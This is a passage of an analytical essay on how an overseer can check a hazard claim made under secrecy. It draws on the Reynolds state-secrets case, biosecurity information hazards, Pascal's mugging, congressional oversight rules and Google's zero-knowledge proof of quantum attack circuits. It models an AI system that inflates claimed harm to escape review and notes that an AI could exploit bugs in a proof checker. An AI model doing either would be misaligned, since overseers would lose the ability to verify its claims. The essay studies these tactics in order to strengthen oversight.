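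So the Third Circuit did not decide whether the report contained a secret about the mission. In a footnote, Aldisert wrote that a court deciding this would have had to consider that the report named the unit running the project, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and described the work as needing a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. He added that a court would have to defer somewhat to the government on this point, because it was nearly impossible to tell what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

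Both sides made stronger claims about the report than that. In a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004), the families told the Supreme Court that the report held "nothing approaching a 'military secret'", and Fisher says it contained no secret material. The Department of Justice argued in a March 2006 brief, *Herring v. United States*, that disclosure could have led an enemy to Project Banshee, an effort to build a pilotless guided weapon. It also relied on the trial judge's finding in the new case that details of the B-29's faults and their remedies could have endangered national security in the wrong hands.

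The government's secrecy claim was stronger for the aeroplane than for the electronics. The Supreme Court accepted the claim mainly because of the secret electronic equipment, but the government concedes in its own brief that the report did not describe that equipment in any depth. It is harder to say whether the engine details would have helped the Soviet Union. The families' argument that the report was harmless is plausible, but the court records don't prove it, and they are even weaker evidence of what Finletter believed when he signed.

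Even with the report released, nobody could show in 2005 that Finletter's secrecy claim had been wrong, because in 1950 he had not specified which passages were dangerous or why. The government later argued that his statement made no specific representation about what the report contained. An overseer who agrees to leave a result sealed for now, and hopes to check the claim once the result is unsealed, should have the claimant write down at the start what the danger is. If that statement would reveal too much, the claimant can lodge it under the same seal.

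Judges had other options at the time. In 1949, in *Cresmer v. United States*, a plaintiff sought a Navy report on another fatal air crash. According to Fisher, the judge read the report privately, found nothing that would reveal a military secret, and ordered the Navy to hand it over. If Kirkpatrick had been able to do the same, he might have blacked out the lines about the squadron and the bombing altitude and given the widows the pages about the engine. If he had thought the engine details were sensitive too, he could at least have said so after reading them.

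Kirkpatrick's answer to the refusal also let the government keep the report secret if it was willing to pay for the crash. This is useful when a judge can't look at the evidence, because it protects a real secret while removing the easiest reason to invent one, which is to win the case. The Supreme Court declined to impose that condition in a civil suit, where the government was only the defendant. It left in place a line of criminal cases in which the government had to choose between revealing its evidence and letting the accused go free.

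### A complaint from people who work on biosecurity

Secrecy can also hide the reasoning behind a whole field's advice. Some people who work on biosecurity within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, complain that senior members avoid discussing specific threats for fear of giving someone ideas. They say the senior members also disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and can't easily explain their judgments without giving examples. Newcomers end up repeating a short list of approved projects without knowing why those projects were chosen.

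Withholding evidence becomes a bigger problem when the field asks outsiders for money or new laws. One proposal is to stockpile powered respirators against an engineered pandemic. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, and they would last only around five years. To justify that expense, an advocate has to explain why ordinary protective equipment would fail against some new pathogen, but won't discuss the pathogen's details. One professor who was broadly sympathetic to the movement said they couldn't see how the field expected to solve a problem whose nature it couldn't discuss.

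A grantmaker in the field replied that information hazards cause only part of this silence. The grantmaker's own organisation also published little for more ordinary reasons, such as the time writing takes and worries about relations with donors, and it could be more open about those matters without endangering anyone. This mix of reasons makes outsiders suspicious, because they can't tell whether someone is keeping quiet to prevent a pandemic or to stay on good terms with a donor.

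Others defend the caution. A researcher on biological risks, responding to a more general call for public discussion, argued that few people can reduce any given risk and that people in the field mostly know who they are. In the researcher's view, telling them privately gets most of the benefit, while publication also reaches criminals who might never have had the idea. The researcher added that most other people can decide how much biosecurity matters from general arguments that are already public.

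That is a good reason to keep a pathogen's details out of the newspapers, but it doesn't justify asking a government for $40 billion without showing the details to anyone there. Officials deciding on the stockpile are among the few people who need to know them. If advocates won't brief even one official in private, the officials have no more evidence to judge by than the overseer of result 412.

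## Why a graver claimed danger can lead to less checking

An overseer with a good reviewer available may still decide against a review because the reviewer might leak the finding. The more harm a leak would do, the smaller the chance of one the overseer can accept. This caution shields a claimant from review whether the finding is really dangerous or is an ordinary result that the claimant calls dangerous.

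### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose the company could ask five reviewers to read result 412. To keep the sums simple, assume that the reviewers cost nothing and always judge correctly, and that the company will leave the result sealed unless the reviewers find it harmless. *p* is the overseer's credence, the probability they give to the hazard claim being true. *B* is the benefit the company loses if a harmless result stays sealed, *H* is the harm the claimant says a leak would do, *n* is the number of reviewers, and *l* is the chance that a given reviewer leaks the result.

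If the claim is false, the check gains *B*, because the company can now use the result. If the claim is true, the result stays sealed, but it has a chance of about *n* × *l* of leaking. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *n* × *l* × *H*

and the claimant escapes a check by claiming a harm greater than

(1 − *p*) × *B* ÷ (*p* × *n* × *l*)

Say the overseer's credence is 50%, the benefit is 10 (in millions of dollars, for instance), and each of the five reviewers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. The threshold is then 2,000. If the claimant says a leak would do harm of 1,000, a check has an expected net benefit of 2.5. If the claimant says 10,000, the same check has an expected net loss of 20.

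The overseer who refuses a check when *H* is 10,000 has calculated correctly. If the danger is that great and 50% is the right credence, five readers are too many. But the claimant supplied the figure for *H* and can raise it just by naming a larger one. Publishing the result unread would be far worse than checking it or keeping it sealed, so it stays sealed, as the claimant wanted.

A claim can escape checking more easily when reviewers make mistakes. If they have a 1% chance of passing a dangerous result as harmless, which the company might then publish, the threshold falls from 2,000 to about 670. This matters for an AI system whose results few experts can follow. The Supreme Court's rule in *Reynolds* came close to treating *H* as infinite, since no need for the evidence could outweigh a military secret.

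### Whether a bigger claim deserves less belief

So far the credence has been assumed to stay at 50% whatever harm the claimant names, which is unrealistic. A neighbour who says a burst pipe has flooded her kitchen is easier to believe than one who says it has flooded the whole town.

If the overseer's credence falls in proportion to 1/*H*, exaggerating the harm no longer discourages checking. Suppose the overseer gives 50% credence to a claimed harm of 1,000, 5% to a harm of 10,000, and 0.5% to a harm of 100,000. The expected harm from a leak is 2.5 in every case, while the expected benefit of the check rises from 5 to nearly 10. Low credence is a reason to check the result but not to publish it unread, since doing so at a claimed harm of 10,000 would still carry an expected harm of 500.

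If credence falls more slowly than this, a large enough claim still avoids a check. For example, if a hundredfold rise in claimed harm cuts credence to a tenth, the claimant in this example avoids a check by claiming a harm above about 11,700. Even if credence falls in proportion to the claimed harm, a check isn't guaranteed, because the overseer might be too credulous at the start. For an overseer who gives 50% credence to a harm of 10,000, the risk of a leak carries an expected harm of 25, and it stays at 25 for every larger claim.

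Philosophers have discussed how fast credence should fall as the claimed stakes rise, under the name Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill vastly more people than there are atoms in the known universe. One standard way to set prior probabilities gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a short program can specify an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and anyone who decides by multiplying the two will pay the stranger.

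In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger offers a reward. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what the wallet holds, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times what it holds, because he doubts that the mugger has the money. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. Instead, he claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite reward. Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected profit is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

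Pascal's credence fell as the promised reward grew, but only while the mugger had to pay it from his own money. It stopped falling once a single power could deliver any amount. Hazard claims also differ in how quickly credence should fall as the claimed harm grows. If a poisoner has to reach each victim separately, a claim of a million deaths deserves far less belief than a claim of ten. A virus that spreads by itself needs much less extra help to get from thousands of deaths to millions, so credence should fall more slowly and the claimant can exaggerate with less loss of credibility. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a version of the mugging that needs no magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it.

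The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that would make credence fall fast enough, and Yudkowsky (2013) explains the reasoning in *Pascal's Muggle*. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of a million others, so a person picked at random is very unlikely to be one of them. The prior probability of being in that position should therefore fall in proportion to the number of people affected. The number then cancels out of the calculation, so the mugger's offer matters only as much as the evidence for it. An overseer would like hazard claims to work this way, because the claimant would have to supply evidence instead of larger numbers.

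Yudkowsky also shows what can go wrong. His mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and the listener gives this a prior probability of one in a googolplex. When the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the listener still refuses to pay, because nothing a human could experience would be strong enough evidence. The same listener has to reject a colleague's excellent new theory of dark energy, because it implies that a googolplex people could one day exist. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory, but he sees no better candidate than Hanson's penalty combined with the complexity penalty.

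The difficulty is much milder for a danger to people now alive. Thirty-three independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, can overcome a penalty of one in eight billion. A bigger problem is that Hanson's argument concerns a person picked at random. A system that a company has set to work on pathogens is much more likely than a random person to find something that could kill millions. The overseer has to adjust for that, but can't derive the size of the adjustment from the penalty.

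### Errors in the argument for danger

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. There is a simple formula for allowing for mistakes in a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. Then

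Pr(*X*) = Pr(*X* given *A*) × Pr(*A*) + Pr(*X* given not *A*) × Pr(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

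Ord and his co-authors think a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Ord and his co-authors suggest separately estimating how likely it is that the theory is adequate, that the model fits the theory and the problem, and that the calculations are correct.

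Doubt of this kind raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Suppose the system argues that result 412 is 99.9% certain to be dangerous. The overseer gives a 99% chance that the theory is adequate, 95% that the model is and 98% that the calculations are right, so the whole argument has about a 92% chance of being sound. If a flawed argument would still leave a 10% chance of danger, the overseer should be about 93% confident that the result is dangerous. The chance that it is harmless has then risen from 0.1% to about 7%. With the same five reviewers and the same benefit, the claimed harm needed to escape a check rises from 2 to about 150.

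The overseer must also apply this doubt to their own reasoning. If they cut credence in proportion to 1/*H*, they will eventually reach one in a billion, and the reasoning behind that figure could be flawed too. With the flaw rates from the report on the catastrophe, credence can't fall below about one in a million, so a claimant could still escape checking by claiming a harm of about 2 billion, measured in millions of dollars. At $10 million per life, that is about 200 million deaths. The penalty for big claims therefore stops most exaggeration, but not claims of harm on that scale.

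Experts give probabilities far smaller than one in a billion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is much greater. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, since the two are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone. An overseer who asked another copy of the same AI system wouldn't get a very independent argument.

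### What defenders gain from knowing

The calculations so far leave out any benefit from learning that a hazard claim is true. But defenders may be able to use that knowledge. If result 412 is a way to break into banks, the company can help the banks change their encryption before anyone else finds the method.

Let *d* be the share of the claimed harm that knowing about the danger would avert. Checking is then worthwhile when

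(1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *d* × *H* > *p* × *n* × *l* × *H*

Both the benefit of preparing and the damage from a leak now grow with the claimed harm. If *d* is greater than *n* × *l*, checking is worthwhile however severe the claimed danger is. With five reviewers who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, *d* only has to exceed 0.5%.

Whether it does depends mainly on what other people are likely to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover and misuse the same method, and that prepared defenders could prevent a tenth of the damage. Then *d* is 1%, and the claimant can't avoid a check by exaggerating the danger. If the chance of misuse is only 1% and defenders could prevent a fifth of the damage, *d* is 0.2%. The threshold rises from 2,000 to about 3,300, but a claimant can still avoid a check by claiming a large enough danger.

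Preparation can also raise the risk of a leak. If fifty engineers have to learn the method to fix the banks' software, and each is as likely to leak it as a reviewer, the total chance of a leak rises to 5.5%. To be worthwhile, preparation then has to avert more than 5.5% of the harm. That threshold is much lower if the engineers can install a fix without learning what it is for.

A claimant might reply that nobody else will find the result for decades and that no defence is possible. If both claims were true, *d* would be close to zero. But the overseer can judge the first claim partly from how many other groups work on the problem and whether they use similar AI systems. The second claim is hard to accept from a claimant who won't let anyone look for a defence.

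### Lowering the chance of a leak

The overseer can also change *n* and *l*. Using one reviewer instead of five raises the threshold from 2,000 to 10,000. If better security also cuts that reviewer's chance of leaking to 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to a million, and preparation needs to avert only 0.001% of the harm. Cryptographic proofs and closely supervised reading rooms can lower the risk. But if defenders gain nothing from a check, a large enough claimed harm will still prevent it unless the chance of a leak is exactly zero.

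The flaw formula also applies to security. Suppose an engineer calculates that a sealed room has a 1 in a billion chance of leaking. Taking that figure at face value raises the threshold to 10 billion. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance of a leak if it is, the real chance of a leak is about 1 in 10,000 and the threshold is only about 100,000.

The overseer should also ask where the result is now. If it is on a server that a dozen administrators can read, it might already leak, and a reviewer adds only a little to that risk. A review that confirmed the danger would give the company a reason to secure or delete that copy, which would prevent some of the harm even if no outside defence existed.

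### Should graver claims need more evidence?

People often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a version for AI safety, in which a safety claim should require stronger evidence when the consequences of its being wrong would be more severe and harder to reverse.

A claimant could also cite Navaie's principle to argue against having a hazard claim reviewed. "Five people can safely read this result" is itself a safety claim, so under the principle it needs stronger evidence the more harm a leak could do.

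Navaie's rules for withheld research, by contrast, call for more checking. A researcher who wants to withhold something must convince a committee with at least one independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how much harm that would do, whether partial disclosure would be enough, and when to reconsider. A missing answer counts against the restriction. If the research will be used to justify releasing an AI system or making a government decision, Navaie asks for a formal standing committee with minutes. He warns that without such a procedure, the exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity".

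These rules require more scrutiny when more depends on the research, which isn't quite the same as when the withheld material is more dangerous. Enlarging the committee also increases the risk of a leak. If the overseer doubles the number of reviewers whenever the claimed harm doubles, the expected harm from leaks quadruples. The overseer can add scrutiny without adding readers by choosing better-qualified reviewers and giving them more time and a more secure room. Current practice falls some way short of the norm. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie was the only coder, so the study gives only a rough idea of the field.

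*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) seems to point in the opposite direction. It defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Its example is the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. The paper considers the objection that a big enough claimed disaster could then be used to block almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help much with result 412, where the overseer has no agreed probability to start from. But the principle needn't favour secrecy, because an overseer can take a warning seriously by investigating it. The *Challenger* engineers wanted NASA to act on their evidence, while the company would have to act on the system's warning without seeing any evidence.

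### Fewer readers for the gravest secrets

Governments let fewer people see their most dangerous secrets. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret according to whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. In a special access programme, even somebody with the right clearance needs specific approval. Limiting the number of readers is sensible if the danger is real, because it reduces the expected harm from leaks. But the officials who run a programme also have a large say in how dangerous its exposure is judged to be, and therefore in how many outsiders can examine it. They could gain by exaggerating the danger, although the rules aren't evidence that they do.

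Congress has responded by letting officials share a secret with fewer legislators, but usually not withhold it from all of them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense can leave information about a special access programme out of reports to the defence committees if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must decide case by case, and must give the omitted information and the reasons for omitting it to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, can waive the usual notice and waiting period for new programmes on similar terms.

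Covert action has a comparable rule. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* explains that presidents are normally expected to inform the full intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, 1980 legislation allows a president to limit advance notice of especially sensitive operations to eight members of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). Sometimes the group is even smaller. FAS's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the Bush administration at first told only four members about its warrantless surveillance programme.

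A separate law covers cases where an official says that even waiting would be too dangerous. The Pentagon protects some programmes with extra secrecy rules called alternative compensatory control measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, the Pentagon must normally notify the defence committees and wait 30 days before starting such a programme. If the Secretary decides that waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage", the programme can start at once, but the Secretary must notify the committees within ten days and justify the decision. The committees can therefore still check a programme when grave danger is claimed, though the check may come after it has started. Since 2021, the same law has also barred the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting these committees' access to classified programmes within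 their jurisdiction, including special access programmes.

In 2022 Congress extended oversight to sensitive programmes that its other reporting laws did not cover, including any that a president sets up directly. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires an agency to notify the four party leaders in Congress and wait 30 days before starting such a programme, and to brief them before spending any money on it. Neither requirement has an emergency exception.

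These provisions don't require the legislators to be able to judge a technical claim. A senator who hears that a weapon design is too dangerous for the full committee may have to rely on the engineers who work on it. In the result 412 example, if reviewers could recognise a harmless finding only one time in ten and otherwise left it sealed, the threshold for escaping a check would fall from 2,000 to 200. An overseer who can allow only one reader should therefore choose someone who can understand the result, even if a more senior person would be easier to trust.

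## Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

The test with an encrypted message needs no reader, and other findings can be tested in a similar way. Suppose result 412 is a fast way to factor large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. The overseer can pick two secret primes of about 300 digits each, multiply them and give the system the product. If the system replies with the two primes, the overseer can confirm the answer with one multiplication. No publicly known method can factor such a number on today's computers, so the overseer has excellent evidence that the system has a new method.

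A demonstration like this treats the method as a black box, and it can go wrong in simple ways. If the system chose the number, it could pick two primes and multiply them. If the overseer keeps the primes in a file on the company's network, an AI system might read them there. As with the encrypted message, the overseer also has to limit how much computing the system can use. The number shouldn't be a key that protects anything, because factoring it would break the key, even in a test.

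The task must also be hard for someone without the method. In April 2026 Project Eleven, a start-up that sells tools for moving to quantum-safe encryption, awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for breaking a 15-bit key with an IBM quantum computer. A 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the researcher Yuval Adam replaced the quantum computer with a source of random numbers, and Lelli's program still found the key. An ordinary computer checked the guesses, and enough random guesses were very likely to include the right key.

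Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, had turned down an invitation to take part. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Quantum Alarm Backfires* reports that he expected luck to matter far more than the quantum hardware. Random numbers did about as well, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and finding the correct key was almost no evidence that the quantum computer had helped.

Even a well-designed demonstration needs a method that the claimant can run today. If the finding is a program for a machine that nobody has built, the claimant has to convince the overseer some other way.

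### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) recount. A toy version needs only multiplication and remainders. Divide every result by 77 and keep the remainder, so that 10 × 10 = 100 becomes 23. The system says it knows a number whose square is 23. The number is 10, but the system wants to keep that secret. One round goes like this:

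1. The system picks a random number, say 15, and sends only its square. 15 × 15 is 225, which becomes 71.
2. The overseer tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the system must send the random number itself. It sends 15, and the overseer checks that the square of 15 is 71.
4. On tails, the system must send the random number multiplied by the secret. 15 × 10 is 150, which becomes 73. The overseer checks that 73 × 73 and 71 × 23 give the same remainder, and both give 16.

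A bluffer can prepare for heads by sending the square of a number it knows, or for tails by choosing its final answer first and working backwards to the number it should send in step 1. It can't prepare for both, because anyone with both answers could find the secret by dividing one by the other. Since it has to send its first number before the coin lands, it fails half the time. With a fresh random number in every round, a bluffer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds, about one in a million of passing twenty, and about one in a trillion of passing forty.

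The overseer learns nothing about the secret. They could have written a perfectly realistic record of the exchange alone, by tossing the coin first and then preparing for that result as a bluffer would. Because someone can produce such a record without knowing the secret, the record can't reveal it, and it wouldn't convince anyone who hadn't seen the coin tossed.

With a number as small as 77, anyone could find the 10 by trial and error. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which finding the square root is as hard as factoring. Bischoff (2026) explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that cryptographers can also build a zero-knowledge proof for any other proof that somebody could verify. For example, they can prove that a certain program, given a hidden input, ran to the end and reported success.

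### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 researchers at Google and their collaborators used this technique to announce a finding that they thought too dangerous to publish. It concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin and Ethereum use to authorise payments. Each user has a public key that others may see and a private key for signing transactions. Ordinary computers can't work out a 256-bit private key from the public one in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Peter Shor's algorithm. Defenders want to know how large that computer would have to be.

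In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) gave a much lower estimate than before of the computing resources needed for the attack. They had designed two circuits, or sequences of operations, to carry it out. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine how long the computer takes). The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The earlier design with the fewest Toffoli gates needed about 200 million of them and roughly twice as many logical qubits.

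A logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical ones. Babbush and colleagues estimated that either circuit would run in 18 to 23 minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier figure. A machine that did half the work before receiving the public key could finish about 9 to 12 minutes after receiving it. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept one before it is recorded. No such machine exists yet. Bischoff puts the record as of July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits.

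The same team had published in full its earlier circuits for attacking other encryption. This time it judged that a detailed blueprint might help criminals or hostile states more than it helped defenders. Software companies usually get a few months to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details, and researchers often wait longer if the flaw is hard to fix. Babbush and colleagues argued that replacing the cryptography under a currency is very hard, so a long delay fit normal practice. Specialists disagree about how much to disclose, and according to the team, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recently argued for both total secrecy and full openness.

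The team could have kept quiet, but people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off preparing for it. The team also didn't want to publish its estimates without evidence. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) point out that a currency depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if it is false. After consulting the U.S. government, the team settled on a zero-knowledge proof.

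### What Google proved

The proof covers one step of the attack, called point addition, which combines two points on the curve into a third and accounts for most of the computation. Google proved a separate statement about each of its two circuits. The first statement is that Google has a circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations, and that this circuit adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs. The second statement is the same except that the limits are 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

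Google wrote a program that simulates a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer, counts its qubits and gates, and checks its answers. It then ran the program, with the circuit as a hidden input, inside software that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the program ran as written without revealing the circuit. Google published the program, the proofs and a hash commitment to each circuit, so it can't later swap in another circuit undetected.

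There was no overseer to toss a coin, so the program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself. Any change to the circuit would have produced a completely different set of inputs, which kept Google from choosing ones that it knew would work. Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, and the test had to rule out only a circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. The chance that such a circuit passes is at most

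0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130

which is less than one in 10^39. A cheat could test one bad circuit after another in private until one passed, but even a trillion trillion attempts would almost certainly fail.

Anyone can work out from there how many gates and qubits the full attack needs. It takes 28 point additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up values in a table. With the first circuit, that comes to 28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000), or about 81 million gates. The table needs another 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both figures are within the claimed 90 million and 1,200. The estimate of half a million physical qubits also rests on assumptions about the hardware, such as one error per thousand operations. The proof doesn't cover these assumptions, which Google defended with ordinary arguments.

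The statement also revealed a little about the method. Readers could tell that the circuit carries out ordinary reversible logic on quantum data, and that it adds several bits' worth of points at a time. Babbush and colleagues thought neither detail would surprise an attacker, because recent published designs share both.

### A false proof that the checker accepted

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a circuit with fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for a real circuit that does this job. Trail of Bits had found bugs that made Google's checking program miscount. Google's original software accepted the false proof, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was false. Google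 has since fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they don't affect Google's scientific claims.

The figure of one in 10^39 holds only if the checking code is sound. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the code has a bug a dishonest claimant could find and use. An accepted proof then has a likelihood ratio of about 100. If the overseer started with odds of 1 to 4 that the finding exists, they should end with odds of 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The proof is still good evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the code were known to be sound.

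One per cent may be too low when the claimant is an AI system that is good at finding bugs. Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor had found a critical flaw in another proof system's library. The flaw, which people on their team confirmed and the developers fixed, would have let a dishonest claimant pass off false statements as true. An AI system that can find such a flaw could exploit it instead of reporting it.

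The checking program can be public even when the finding can't, so an overseer can invite several independent teams to attack the program before accepting any proof from it. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had released its simulator with good documentation. Even with the bugs fixed, somebody with a large enough quantum computer could forge Google's proof, because the proof itself relies on elliptic-curve cryptography.

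### How the secret got out

On 1 June 2026, two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Its circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He described the design in full and released the code, as earlier researchers had done, but did not discuss the arguments about secrecy in the paper.

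Gidney, who had found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney admits that the team hadn't expected its secret to last the year. The part of point addition that uses the most resources is a multiplication, and four months before the proofs, the team had published a space-saving way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper with elliptic curves in mind could work out the rest, and Gidney says Schrottenloher did so. Others had come close to guessing. In early April, Marcel Tiepelt wrote in the mailing-list thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) that the results were "not so surprising" and that he thought they probably came from optimisations like those in published work.

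Gidney also gives three reasons why such a proof is a poor way to keep a secret, even when the authors haven't already published the main idea.

The announcement draws attention, and because quantum computing is a small field, he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. His example is ECDSA.Fail, a public contest that Eigen Labs launched on 30 May using the checking software Google had released (The Block, *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack*, 2026). The paper *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed for the lowest score, calculated as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had cut the score by 86%, to less than half of Google's.

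Long and colleagues caution that the comparison with Google isn't like for like, partly because the contest supplied one of the two points in a simpler form. When they adapted the winning circuit for the full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, still fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. Progress continued into the autumn. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) cite a published estimate of about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates for the entire attack, compared with up to 70 million gates for Google. Using a circuit from the contest, they also showed how to split the attack into 102 shorter runs. The largest is 3.87 times smaller than the single run in that estimate, but the runs require much more work in total.

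Gidney's next reason is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A proof removes the fear of wasting months on something impossible more thoroughly than a rumour would. It may also indicate where to look. Trail of Bits compared Google's published qubit count with older designs and inferred which obstacle Google must have overcome.

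Finally, criminals learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that once machines can run an efficient attack, it would be foolish to prove that you alone know it. For result 412, thieves would learn whose servers to break into.

He concludes: "We should just publish openly."

### The case for the proof

The people who have to replace the cryptography need to know early how much computing power an attack would take, but they can do their work without the circuit. The Block reports an estimate from June that about 7 million bitcoin sit at addresses whose public keys are visible, and Ethereum is aiming for full protection only by December 2029. Jieyi Long, the lead author of the paper on the contest, says the matter is urgent because the remedy takes years. Google's announcement gave these people a credible estimate of that computing power two months before anybody published a comparable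 circuit.

Secrecy would have been more useful if quantum computers had been closer. Gidney puts the chance that machines able to run the attack could exist within years between 10% and 50%. If they arrive that soon, some companies will still be using the old cryptography, and publishing a more efficient attack might help thieves more than defenders. That argument initially persuaded the team not to publish. But the remedy takes years, so a two-month delay does little good.

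It is also hard to say how much sooner the secret came out because of the proof. Schrottenloher worked from papers that were already public, and if Google had published the circuits in March, attackers would have had them then. The contest is better evidence for Gidney's view, since he calls it a direct consequence of Google's paper and it ran on Google's software. Full publication might still have led to a similar contest, with a better starting point. A secret would probably have lasted longer if less of its groundwork had been published.

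The proof's statement about the circuits appears to have been true, since other people have now publicly built circuits of about the same size. The proof can't have done much to convince specialists like Tiepelt, who found the numbers plausible anyway. Such a proof would matter more if it came from a claimant nobody had reason to trust.

### Which part of a hazard claim the proof reaches

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the finding behind a hazard claim exists when the finding is a formal object, such as a circuit, a program or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The claimant must say publicly what the object does. If the system offers to prove only that it has a correct proof of some unnamed theorem, it could satisfy the checker with a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. To prove anything of interest about result 412, the system has to state what the result achieves, which may be unsafe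 if the result is an idea hazard.

Sometimes proving the statement also establishes the danger. If the system proves that it has a program that breaks a widely used cipher on an ordinary laptop, the danger needs no separate evidence. Google's proof showed that a circuit adds points on a curve, but it didn't show whether anyone will build a machine with half a million good physical qubits before the currencies change their cryptography, and the danger depends on that.

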